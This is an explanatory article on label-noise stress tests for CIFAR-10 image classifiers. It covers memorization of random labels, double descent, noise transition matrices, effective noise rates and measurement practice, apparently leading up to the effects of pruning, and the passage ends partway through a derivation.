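# Label noise as a stress test for image classifiers, and how pruning changes the result

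## What the test does and why labels are corrupted on purpose

A label-noise test trains an image classifier on data in which some labels are deliberately wrong, then measures its accuracy on correctly labelled images. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* splits them into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with equal numbers of each class in both. In a typical test, the experimenter picks a fifth of the training images (10,000) and replaces each one's label with a wrong one, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled as a truck. The test labels stay the same. The experimenter trains one network on this mixture and an identical network on the original labels, then compares their accuracy on the test images to see how much the wrong labels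 reduced it.

The classifier assigns each image to one of the ten classes. In this work it is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which start out random. A training label is the class that the data set gives for a training image. During training, the network predicts classes for a small batch of images, a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and an optimizer (usually stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure treats wrong and right labels alike, so it trains the network to fit both. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the network assigns to their true class, and test error is the share it gets wrong. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives about 10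 percent accuracy.

A small network for CIFAR-10 has one or two million weights. With all of them in place it is a dense network. Pruning sets some of them permanently to zero, often the ones that were closest to zero already, and leaves a pruned network. (Some researchers also use "pruning" for throwing out training examples. That is data pruning, a different operation. Pruning a network removes weights and leaves all 50,000 images where they were, wrong labels included.)

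Researchers corrupt labels on purpose so that they know which ones are wrong. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) traces natural labelling errors to poor images, expert mistakes, disagreement between labellers and data-entry slips. It gives an estimated error rate of 20 percent for Food101-N, a large set of food photographs, but nobody has a list of which labels in such a set are wrong. CIFAR-10 was curated, and researchers generally assume its labels are correct, so an experimenter can corrupt some of them and keep a record of which ones she changed. She can then vary the number of wrong labels while keeping the images, network and training settings fixed, and check for each mislabelled image whether the network predicts the true class or the wrong label. She must also choose how to draw the wrong labels, and people disagree about whether a good score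 amounts to robustness.

That image-by-image check gives the memorized fraction, which is the share of mislabelled training images for which the network predicts the wrong label they were given. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) point out in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* that the chance level is above zero, because a network can match some of the wrong labels by luck, and they report a version that subtracts this chance level.

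### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

Most of this work builds on an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random class and trained several standard networks on the result, using the same settings as for the true labels. The new labels had no relation to the images, so there was no pattern to learn. The networks still fitted nearly all of the labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

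| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

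None of these runs used the usual restraints on overfitting. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, small Inception and the fully connected networks still fit the random labels, but small AlexNet failed to converge on them. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the label-noise test itself, in which only some of the labels are corrupted. They replaced each label, with some probability, with a class drawn at random. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the labels approached pure noise. So a network can fit all the wrong labels and still classify new images far better than chance, as long as enough of the labels are right.

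This was awkward for the idea that a network's size limits overfitting. The classical guarantees have the form "test error is at most training error plus a penalty", where the penalty grows with the richness of the whole family of functions that the model could represent. One standard measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, asks how well the best function $f$ in the family $F$ can match random labels $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$, on the training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, averaged over many draws of the labels:

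$$\text{richness}(F) = \underset{\sigma}{\text{average}}\;\max_{f \in F}\;\frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}$$

The random-label experiment measures this quantity almost directly and gives a value of about 1, its maximum. A penalty that large makes the guarantee useless. Small Inception has the same number of weights whichever labels it trains on, but the gap between its training and test accuracy is 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A measure that depends only on the network therefore cannot explain both gaps.

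A network can fit arbitrary labels with far fewer than a million weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. That is a sixteenth of the number in small Inception, which would still have some 165,000 weights after 90 percent were pruned. The theorem applies to a specially constructed network and shows only that suitable weights exist, so it doesn't guarantee that SGD would find them in a pruned Inception. But it is a reason not to assume that even heavy pruning would prevent a network from fitting the wrong labels.

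How new was any of this? *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) dates the puzzle of oversized networks that still generalize to the 1990s and credits the random-label experiment with sharpening it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that generalization ever needed rethinking. He points to older guarantees that charge for the particular function that training finds and ignore the size of the family it came from. Except with a small probability $\delta$, which the user chooses,

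$$E_{\text{new}}(h) \le E_{\text{train}}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(\delta\,P(h)\right)}{2n}}$$

where $E_{\text{new}}(h)$ is the expected error of the function $h$ on new data, $E_{\text{train}}(h)$ its training error, $\Delta$ the range of the error measure, $n$ the number of training examples, and $P(h)$ a weight fixed in advance that favours simple functions. A function that compresses into a small file gets a small penalty, however many weights produced it. One that has to store 50,000 arbitrary labels does not compress, and pays for it. Wilson also reproduces the partly corrupted CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, which fits every altered label and degrades gradually as their number grows.

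That is a strong reply to the claim that theory had nothing to offer, but it does not refute the experimental result. Both sides agree that the number of weights is a poor guide to whether a network will overfit, which is what matters to someone running the test.

### Shared patterns come before individual wrong labels

Networks can memorize an entire data set, but Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks don't learn ordinary data that way. In one experiment, they trained a small network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified some examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the differences between examples looked like chance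 variation. If the network stored examples one by one, they would all be about equally hard to learn, so the easy ones must be benefiting from something they share with others.

For their second result, they gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy through training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the noise. Roughly, thousands of correctly labelled cat images all push the weights the same way, while the mislabelled ones push in scattered directions and partly cancel, so the network learns the common pattern early and the exceptions later, one at a time.

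Arpit and colleagues also counted how many images sat so near a boundary between classes that an imperceptible change of pixels would flip the prediction. That count rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real structure to fitting noise, which suggests that wrong labels force it to learn many small exceptions. They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, hindered the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. Zhang and colleagues had found that such restraints were not what makes networks generalize. That may be right, but the restraints can still slow memorization a good deal.

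The shared pattern a network learns may not be the one the experimenter intended. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST training image an incorrect label, drawn evenly from the nine wrong classes, test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The network had learned from the labels which digit each image is *not*. Labels drawn from all ten classes don't contain this information, so the networks in the table above score at chance rather than below it.

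More recent work questions whether fitting the wrong labels late in training always hurts test performance, though it doesn't dispute the order of learning. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and 1,400 images of automobiles randomly labelled as cats or dogs. Small and shallow networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Large, deep convolutional networks hardly got worse, and reached their best test performance after fitting every random label. We therefore shouldn't expect every network to show the late decline that Arpit and colleagues saw in a small convolutional network.

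### Interpolation and double descent

A network interpolates when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. In practice, experimenters set a cut-off, and Baygorrea and Gomes use 99.9 percent accuracy on the training labels as given. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, an interpolating network scores 100 percent against the given labels but only 80 percent against the images' true classes, and its memorized fraction is 1.

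Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, argued that the textbook curve of test error against model size is the left half of a longer curve, called double descent. Error starts high because the model is too small to capture much, falls as the model grows, then rises as it begins to fit accidents of the training data. Error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit every training label. Textbooks long treated interpolation as a sign of failure, but as the model grows further, error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. On 10,000 MNIST digits, a simple model's error peaked at 10,000 features, where its predictions were worthless, and fell dramatically as Belkin and colleagues added more.

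Label noise makes the peak in test error much easier to see. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained versions of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, at many different widths for 4,000 epochs each. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off around the threshold. With wrong labels in the training set, it rose to a peak, and more noise moved the peak towards larger networks, because fitting a noisier set takes a larger network. Their intuition is that at the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit all the labels, and fitting the wrong ones damages the function everywhere else. A much larger network has many ways to fit them, and SGD can find one that limits the effect of the wrong labels to nearby inputs.

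The threshold depends on training as well as model size. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. They expect higher test error when that number is near the size of the training set. Longer training raises the number, so a single large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during one run. The definition is somewhat loose because "close to zero" needs a cut-off, and they concede that they chose theirs (10 percent error) by rule of thumb.

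Double descent is also easy to avoid, because a network that stops training before it fits the wrong labels never reaches the threshold. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that this makes double descent less relevant in practice. This objection matters less in a label-noise test, where experimenters often train to the end to see what the wrong labels do. Nakkiran and colleagues also found one exception. When they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 (a companion set with 100 classes) with no added noise, a peak remained even with the best possible stopping point.

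The cause of double descent in deep networks is still not fully settled. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks of varying width on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels randomized, and found the usual peak in the test loss of single networks. When they averaged the predictions of eight networks, trained with added randomness to sample many different fits, the loss showed no pronounced peak. With all labels random, single networks near the interpolation threshold made confident errors that differed from one network to another. Their test loss was 8.659, against 2.303 for the average, which is the loss of a model that gives each of the ten classes equal probability.

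Pruning removes weights, so it moves a network to the left on the graph. Depending on where the dense network started, that could take it up towards the peak, or over the peak and down into the valley.

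## Choosing the kind and rate of label noise

The nominal noise rate, $\rho$ in the formulas below, is the share of images picked for relabelling. The effective noise rate is the share that end up with a wrong label. For example, picking 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set produces 10,000 wrong labels if the new labels are drawn only from the nine incorrect classes, but about 9,000 if they are drawn uniformly from all ten, because some images get their correct label back. A quoted rate is usually the nominal one, so both experiments could be reported as 20 percent noise, and the reader needs to know the relabelling rule to tell them apart.

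### Four rules for the new label

Baygorrea and Gomes set four such rules side by side. Having picked an image, the experimenter can:

- draw the new label evenly from the wrong classes only (nine of them in CIFAR-10);
- draw it evenly from all the classes, in which case the true class sometimes comes up and the label stays right;
- shuffle the labels of all the picked images among themselves, which is a permutation;
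- give the image the label of one fixed other class, normally the next in the list. This is pair-flip noise. In CIFAR-10's usual order, every picked cat becomes a deer and every picked truck an airplane.

The first two rules are both called symmetric noise. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (2020) found both in earlier work. Cordeiro and Carneiro call them "symm-exc" and "symm-inc", for excluding and including the true label.

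A transition matrix states such a rule exactly. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an image whose true class is $i$ carries the label $j$, so every row adds up to 1. With $K$ classes, a draw from the wrong classes gives

$$Q_{\text{wrong}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho & \frac{\rho}{K-1} & \cdots & \frac{\rho}{K-1}\\ \frac{\rho}{K-1} & 1-\rho & \cdots & \frac{\rho}{K-1}\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots\\ \frac{\rho}{K-1} & \frac{\rho}{K-1} & \cdots & 1-\rho \end{pmatrix}$$

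and a draw from all classes gives

$$Q_{\text{all}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho+\frac{\rho}{K} & \frac{\rho}{K} & \cdots & \frac{\rho}{K}\\ \frac{\rho}{K} & 1-\rho+\frac{\rho}{K} & \cdots & \frac{\rho}{K}\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots\\ \frac{\rho}{K} & \frac{\rho}{K} & \cdots & 1-\rho+\frac{\rho}{K} \end{pmatrix}$$

The extra $\rho/K$ on the diagonal is the share of images that draw their own class again. It is easy to get wrong. Cordeiro and Carneiro's survey prints $\rho/(K-1)$ for both kinds, while *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) has the correct entries for a draw from all classes. Pair-flip noise puts all the wrong labels of a class in one place:

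$$Q_{\text{pair}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho & \rho & 0 & \cdots & 0\\ 0 & 1-\rho & \rho & \cdots & 0\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \ddots & \vdots\\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & 1-\rho & \rho\\ \rho & 0 & \cdots & 0 & 1-\rho \end{pmatrix}$$

If the experimenter picks the same share of every class, permuting the chosen images' labels has the same noise matrix as redrawing them uniformly from all $K$ classes. One in $K$ of the shuffled labels belongs to any given class, so an image gets its own class back with probability $1/K$ under either method. The one difference is that a permutation keeps exactly 5,000 CIFAR-10 images under each label, while a random draw lets the counts drift by a few dozen.

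"Asymmetric noise" can mean pair-flip, but on CIFAR-10 it usually means a hand-made map between similar classes: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse, and cat and dog to each other. This map changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so relabelling 40 percent of the images in those classes gives 10,000 wrong labels, an effective rate of 20 percent. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that one earlier study used the circular flip of every class instead, which gives 20,000 wrong labels at 40 percent. On CIFAR-100, the usual asymmetric rule flips each class to the next one within its group of five related classes, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. This changes labels in every class, so the effective rate equals the nominal rate.

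### Counting the wrong labels

Under a draw from all classes, the expected effective rate is $\rho - \rho/K$, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 the arithmetic is:

| Nominal rate | Wrong labels: draw from wrong classes, or pair-flip | Wrong labels: draw from all classes, or permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | about 4,500 |
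| 20% | 10,000 | about 9,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 | about 22,500 |

To get 10,000 wrong labels from a draw over all ten classes, the experimenter has to pick 22.2 percent of the images. On CIFAR-100, almost every redrawn label is wrong, because an image draws its own class only once in a hundred times, and the right-hand column would read 4,950, 9,900 and 24,750. All of these counts shrink if some images are first set aside for validation. With 2,000 held out, 10 percent of the remainder is 4,800.

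The method of choosing which images to relabel matters less. Zhang and colleagues relabelled each image independently with a given probability, so at 20 percent the total varies by about 90 images either way. Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled a fixed number from each class. On CIFAR-10 the two methods give nearly the same data. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and independent relabelling at 20 percent picks 100 of them, give or take 9, so some classes are noticeably noisier than others. Fixing the number per class is therefore better for comparing classes.

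### When the true class loses its lead

Whether a training set with half its labels wrong is still usable depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. At a nominal noise rate of 50 percent, 2,500 of the 5,000 cat images keep the label "cat". If the wrong labels are drawn uniformly from the other nine classes, each of those classes gets about 278 of the remaining images, or 5.6 percent of the total, so "cat" is still by far the most common label. Under pair-flip noise, all 2,500 remaining images are labeled "deer", so the two labels are equally common.

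The lead of the true class over its strongest rival is the diagonal entry of the matrix minus the largest other entry in the row:

$$\text{lead}_{\text{wrong}} = 1-\frac{K}{K-1}\rho, \qquad \text{lead}_{\text{all}} = 1-\rho, \qquad \text{lead}_{\text{pair}} = 1-2\rho$$

Setting each to zero gives the rate at which the true class stops being the likeliest label. For a draw from the wrong classes this is $\rho = (K-1)/K$, or 90 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99 percent on CIFAR-100. For a draw from all classes it is 100 percent. The two agree once we convert to effective rates, since relabelling every CIFAR-10 image from all ten classes also leaves 90 percent of the labels wrong. At that point every label is equally likely for every image, and there is nothing left to learn. (Beyond 90 percent, a draw from the wrong classes makes the true class the rarest label, as in the MNIST run that scored below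 chance.)

For pair-flip noise the limit is 50 percent, although the labels still contain enough information to distinguish the classes at that rate. Half the cats are labelled "cat" and half "deer", while half the deer are labelled "deer" and half "dog", so somebody who knew the rule could still tell cats from deer. A network that outputs the most likely label can't, because two labels are equally likely for each class. At 100 percent the labels would be consistent again but renamed, and a network could learn them all and score close to zero on the test. The cat–dog swap in the hand-made map is worse because at 50 percent both classes have the same mix of labels, so knowing the rule doesn't help.

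Experimenters therefore keep these kinds of noise below 50 percent. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) used pair-flip noise at 45 percent, where the true class leads by only 10 points, and said that beyond 50 percent a network could not learn the classes without additional assumptions. In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) stopped at 40 percent for asymmetric noise. Symmetric noise is the better choice for a run at 50 percent.

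A small lead of the correct label over each wrong one can be enough if there are plenty of images. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST and still got test accuracy above 90 percent. If the random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, about 11 of every 101 images of a digit are labelled correctly and about 10 are given each wrong label, a lead of about one percentage point. But they kept all the clean examples, and they found that training at such noise rates takes a considerably larger data set. In the usual CIFAR-10 test the total stays at 50,000, so every wrong label replaces a correct one. We can therefore use the lead to work out when the signal is gone, but not how far accuracy will have fallen before then.

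### Which rule the main studies used

DivideMix, by Li and colleagues, is a common point of comparison for accuracy under noise. It sorts training images by their loss and discards the labels that look wrong. Li and colleagues draw symmetric noise from all classes, including the true one. Two later studies that supply much of the evidence on pruning use different rules. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) draws only from the other classes. *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes its symmetric noise as a random permutation of the labels of the chosen fraction. In Han and colleagues' example matrix for five classes at 50 percent noise, the true class keeps 50 percent of the labels and each other class receives 12.5 percent, which fits a draw from the wrong classes.

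| Study | Rule for the new label | Nominal rates on CIFAR-10 | Effective rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Draw from all classes | 20, 50, 80, 90% | 18, 45, 72, 81% |
| He and colleagues | Permutation | 20, 40, 80% | about 18, 36, 72% |
| Jin and colleagues (VGG-16 network) | Draw from wrong classes | 15, 30, 60% | 15, 30, 60% |
| Han and colleagues | Draw from wrong classes | 20, 50% | 20, 50% |
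| Han and colleagues | Pair-flip | 45% | 45% |

A noise rate of 20 percent is about 9,000 wrong labels in Li and colleagues and in He and colleagues, but 10,000 in Han and colleagues. Neither pruning study used a rate of 10 or 50 percent.

Whether symmetric noise draws replacement labels from all classes or only the wrong ones makes little difference at low rates but can make a large one at high rates. Li and colleagues tested DivideMix on CIFAR-10 under both rules. Its accuracy was about the same at a nominal 20 percent noise, but at 80 percent it was 93.2 percent with draws from all classes and 79.8 percent with draws from only the wrong ones. One might expect this gap because, at 80 percent noise, the correct label's share exceeds each wrong label's by 20 percentage points under the first rule and 11 under the second. At 50 percent the leads are 50 and 44 points, so results at that rate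 also need the rule stated beside them.

### What 10, 20 and 50 percent are good for, and why to run zero

A noise rate of 10 percent tests how sensitive a network is to label errors. It is close to the error rate that a carelessly labelled data set might have, and it is enough to change the course of training in some networks. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) trained networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 at noise rates from 0 to 10 percent, with ten random seeds for each combination. Double descent never appeared during training at rates below 2.5 percent. At 10 percent it was strong in the wide networks, but narrow networks showed little or none at any noise rate, so an experimenter who sees no effect at 10 percent may be using a narrow network.

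Twenty percent is the best rate for comparing results with other studies, since three of the four in the table include it. It also produces a clearer double descent than lower rates. In *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), the test error of five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 peaked higher as label noise rose from 0 to 10 to 20 percent.

A noise rate of 50% is useful for testing networks under severe noise and for separating networks or training methods that perform similarly at 20%. Its drawback is that the network trains on 25,000 wrong labels and also on only half as many correct ones as it would with clean data, so two things change at once. Training on only the 25,000 correctly labelled images would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the missing correct labels.

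These runs are hard to interpret without a matching run at zero noise, because networks differ greatly in accuracy even without added noise. An accuracy of 50 percent under noise would be a large drop for Zhang et al.'s small Inception but no drop for their network with one hidden layer. The zero-noise run also shows which patterns depend on noise, such as the CIFAR-10 peak that Nakkiran et al. found. He et al. saw accuracy fall, rise and fall again as they pruned networks trained on noisy labels, but could not detect that pattern at zero noise.

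CIFAR-10 contains some labelling errors before any noise is added, and *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) states that its noise rate counts only the added errors. The original errors make little difference on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has many more doubtful labels, which is why *When and how epochwise double descent happens* left it out. A run with 2 percent added noise on CIFAR-100 would be hard to interpret.

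### Putting the noise in

The experimenter should draw the wrong labels once, before training starts, and keep them fixed. Zhang and colleagues explain that their networks could fit random labels because those labels stayed the same from one epoch to the next. Redrawing the labels every epoch turns the test into a different experiment, because there is no lasting wrong label to memorize. With a nominal noise rate of 20 percent and replacement labels drawn from all ten classes, an image of a cat would be labeled "cat" in about 131 of 160 epochs and given each other label in about 3.

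Redrawing labels during training can even improve accuracy. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, redrew labels for every small batch to prevent overfitting. At a redraw rate of 10 or 20 percent, their small convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 test images better than it did with no noise. At 50 percent it learned more slowly and did worse than at the smaller rates. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, have since proved a version of this for a two-layer network and two classes, where each input has an informative part and a pure-noise part. When the informative part is weak, ordinary training fits the training set but still has a test error of at least 24 percent. Flipping a small, freshly chosen share of labels at every step stops the network from memorizing the noise part, and test error becomes very small.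 The proof covers an idealized case, but they also saw the benefit in a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 images with added pixel noise. An experimenter who redraws labels by accident could therefore conclude that label noise doesn't harm her network, or that it improves it.

The dense network and every pruned version of it need the same noisy labels. Pruning usually alternates between removing weights and retraining. If the script draws new labels at the start of each round, then at 20 percent noise only a fifth of the images picked for relabeling in one round are picked again in the next. The network then retrains with correct labels on most of the images that were mislabeled before.

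She should also store the original and new labels for every image, as *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* did before each experiment. Both are needed to compute the memorized fraction and check the effective rate. A list of the images picked for relabeling is not enough, because when new labels are drawn from all ten classes, about 1,000 of the 10,000 images picked at a 20 percent rate keep the right label. If those images were counted as noise, a network that classified every image correctly would appear to have memorized a tenth of the noise.

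One run is not enough, because results vary with the starting weights and with which images get the wrong labels. Jin and colleagues ran each experiment three times, fixing a set of random labels before each run, and He and colleagues ran their CIFAR experiments three times. Jin and colleagues treat two results as different if the mean difference over three runs is at least one standard deviation from zero. This rule is lenient, because if the differences follow a normal distribution, two equally good networks would be counted as different more than a fifth of the time. Testing for small differences between a dense and a pruned network therefore requires more than three seeds.

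The test labels should stay clean. Suppose she corrupted them too, by a draw from the wrong classes at the same rate. A network with true accuracy $a$ would then score

$$a_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{\rho}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{K}{K-1}\rho\right)a$$

because a correct prediction counts only if the label survived, and a wrong one counts if the label happened to flip to the same class. Nakkiran and colleagues mention this linear relation. The factor in front of $a$ is the lead from before, and it squeezes differences together: at 50 percent noise on CIFAR-10, networks with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent would score 45.6 and 41.1.

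A linear rescaling can't create or remove a peak, which makes one published result hard to explain. *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) found double descent on CIFAR-10 only when both the training and the evaluation labels were noisy. Noisy training labels alone gave at most a plateau. Nakkiran and colleagues saw clear peaks with clean test labels, so something else in the set-up probably made the difference. Still, the result is another reason not to evaluate a network on corrupted labels.

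Experimenters also have to choose between clean and noisy labels for the validation images, which are held out of training and used to pick settings or a stopping point. Clean labels suit a study of what noise does to a network, while noisy labels match the situation of a user who has no trustworthy labels. Noisy validation is less precise. On 2,000 images at 50 percent symmetric noise, a true difference of one point shrinks to 0.44 points, while chance alone moves each score by about 1.1 points. With pair-flip noise it can also mislead, because mistakes in the direction of the flip are sometimes counted as correct. Jin and colleagues hold out 2,000 training images and choose the best sparsity by validation error, but their description doesn't make clear whether those labels were noisy. Experimenters should report which kind they used and, if they want clean validation labels, split off those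 images before adding noise.

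## Measuring how far accuracy falls in an unpruned network

The fall is the gap in test accuracy between the clean-label run and the noisy-label run. Accuracy under noise can change by tens of percentage points within a single run, so the experimenter should record both the best accuracy, which is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, and the last accuracy, which is measured at the end of training and preferably averaged over several final epochs. Best accuracy can be far higher, because networks tend to learn shared patterns before they learn individual wrong labels. It also slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because an epoch chosen by its test score is chosen partly by luck.

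### What to record besides test accuracy

Test accuracy doesn't show whether a network memorized the wrong labels or just learned too little from the right ones. To find out, the experimenter runs the network on the $N$ mislabelled training images, without random crops or flips, and sorts its predictions into three groups:

$$M = \frac{\text{predictions equal to the wrong label}}{N}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{predictions equal to the true class}}{N}, \qquad O = 1 - M - R$$

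$M$ is the memorized fraction, the share of mislabelled images that the network assigns to their wrong label. $R$ is the share that it still assigns to their true class, and $O$ is the share that it assigns to some third class. Suppose 10,000 images carry wrong labels and the network gives 8,500 of them their true class, 300 their wrong label and 1,200 something else. Then $M$ is 3 percent, $R$ is 85 percent and $O$ is 12 percent. For an untrained network that guesses evenly among ten classes, $M$ and $R$ are both about 10 percent. Because $M$ is low in both cases, $R$ is needed to tell a network that resists label noise from one that has learned nothing.

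Training accuracy is a poor substitute for $M$. If $\eta$ is the effective noise rate and $A_{\text{right}}$ the accuracy on the correctly labelled training images, then accuracy on the labels as given is

$$A_{\text{given}} = (1-\eta)\,A_{\text{right}} + \eta M$$

When 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a network that fits all the correct labels and half of the wrong ones reaches 95 percent training accuracy, which looks like ordinary successful training.

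Baygorrea and Gomes tracked test accuracy and the memorized fraction $M$ in fully connected networks, with new labels drawn only from the wrong classes. At 40 percent noise, test accuracy peaked at 96.5 percent around epoch 5. $M$ reached 10 percent only at epoch 12, 50 percent at epoch 20 and 90 percent at about epoch 45. By the end of training, $M$ was 98 percent and test accuracy had dropped to 65.9 percent. At 60 percent noise, test accuracy fell from a peak of 94.8 percent to 43.0 percent at the end.

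A high memorized fraction does not always go with a large late drop, however, as the large convolutional networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová showed.

Another useful measure is the forget fraction from *Forget Me Not* (2025), the share of test images that the network classified correctly at some earlier epoch but gets wrong at the end of training. The gap between best and last accuracy understates forgetting because newly correct images offset the forgotten ones. If a network loses 1,500 of 10,000 test images after its best epoch and gains 1,000 others, accuracy falls by 5 points but the forget fraction is 15 percent. In a ResNet18 trained on subsets of CIFAR-100, the forget fraction was much larger with a tenth of the training data than with larger subsets.

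All of these measures need trusted labels. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, propose one that doesn't. For each training image they compute the gradient of the last layer, meaning the direction in which that image alone would shift the layer's weights. They then count roughly how many independent directions the gradients spread over. If $p_k$ is the share of the total spread that lies along direction $k$, the count is

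$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

which is 1 if all the spread lies along one line and 50 if it is even over 50 directions. Mislabelled images add gradients in unusual directions, so the rank climbs while the network is memorizing. Its peak rose from 28.9 with clean labels to 97.1 at 60 percent noise. At the peak, they also ranked images by how much removing each one would lower the count. Between 69 and 96 percent of the top 100 were mislabelled, depending on the data set and network.

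The rank collapses again once the network has fitted the wrong labels. A single low reading could therefore mean either that memorization hasn't started or that it has finished, so the experimenter has to track the rank throughout training.

### The fall at 20 and 50 percent

The 2020 DivideMix paper includes a baseline with no protection against label noise. Li and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 300 epochs with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. They drew the replacement labels from all classes and reported "last accuracy" as the average over the final ten epochs.

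| Nominal noise rate | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, last | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 37.3% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 3.5% |

On CIFAR-10, raising label noise from 20 to 50 percent lowers best accuracy by 7.4 points and last accuracy by 24.8 points. The measured effect of the extra noise therefore differs by a factor of about three depending on which accuracy a study reports.

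On CIFAR-100 with 20 percent noise, the network lost only 0.2 points after its best epoch, but the table has no zero-noise run to compare it with. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, by a team led by a different Li (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), reports 77.1 percent for the same architecture on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Noise had therefore already lowered accuracy by about 15 points at the best epoch, so a small gap between best and last accuracy doesn't show that noise did little harm.

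Li, Zhang and colleagues also averaged over the last ten epochs and drew new labels from all classes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.0 percent with clean labels to 84.4 percent at a nominal 20 percent noise and 58.5 percent at 50 percent, drops of 10.6 and 36.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 77.1 percent to 63.2 and 40.2 percent, drops of 13.9 and 36.9 points. These averages are all within 3 points of the DivideMix baseline, which is good agreement for separate sets of runs. But the standard deviation for CIFAR-10 at 50 percent noise was 1.5 points, so a single run there isn't enough to establish a difference of a point or two between networks.

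### What a complete memorizer would score

Is a fall of 36 points a lot? It helps to know what to expect from a network that memorizes everything. The following prediction is simple arithmetic and comes from none of these papers. Suppose the network treats a new image like the training images that most resemble it, and outputs whatever label one of them carries. If $a_0$ is its accuracy after training on clean labels, it finds an image of the right class with probability $a_0$, and that image carries the right label with probability $1-\eta$. So

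$$a_{\text{memorizer}} \approx a_0\,(1-\eta)$$

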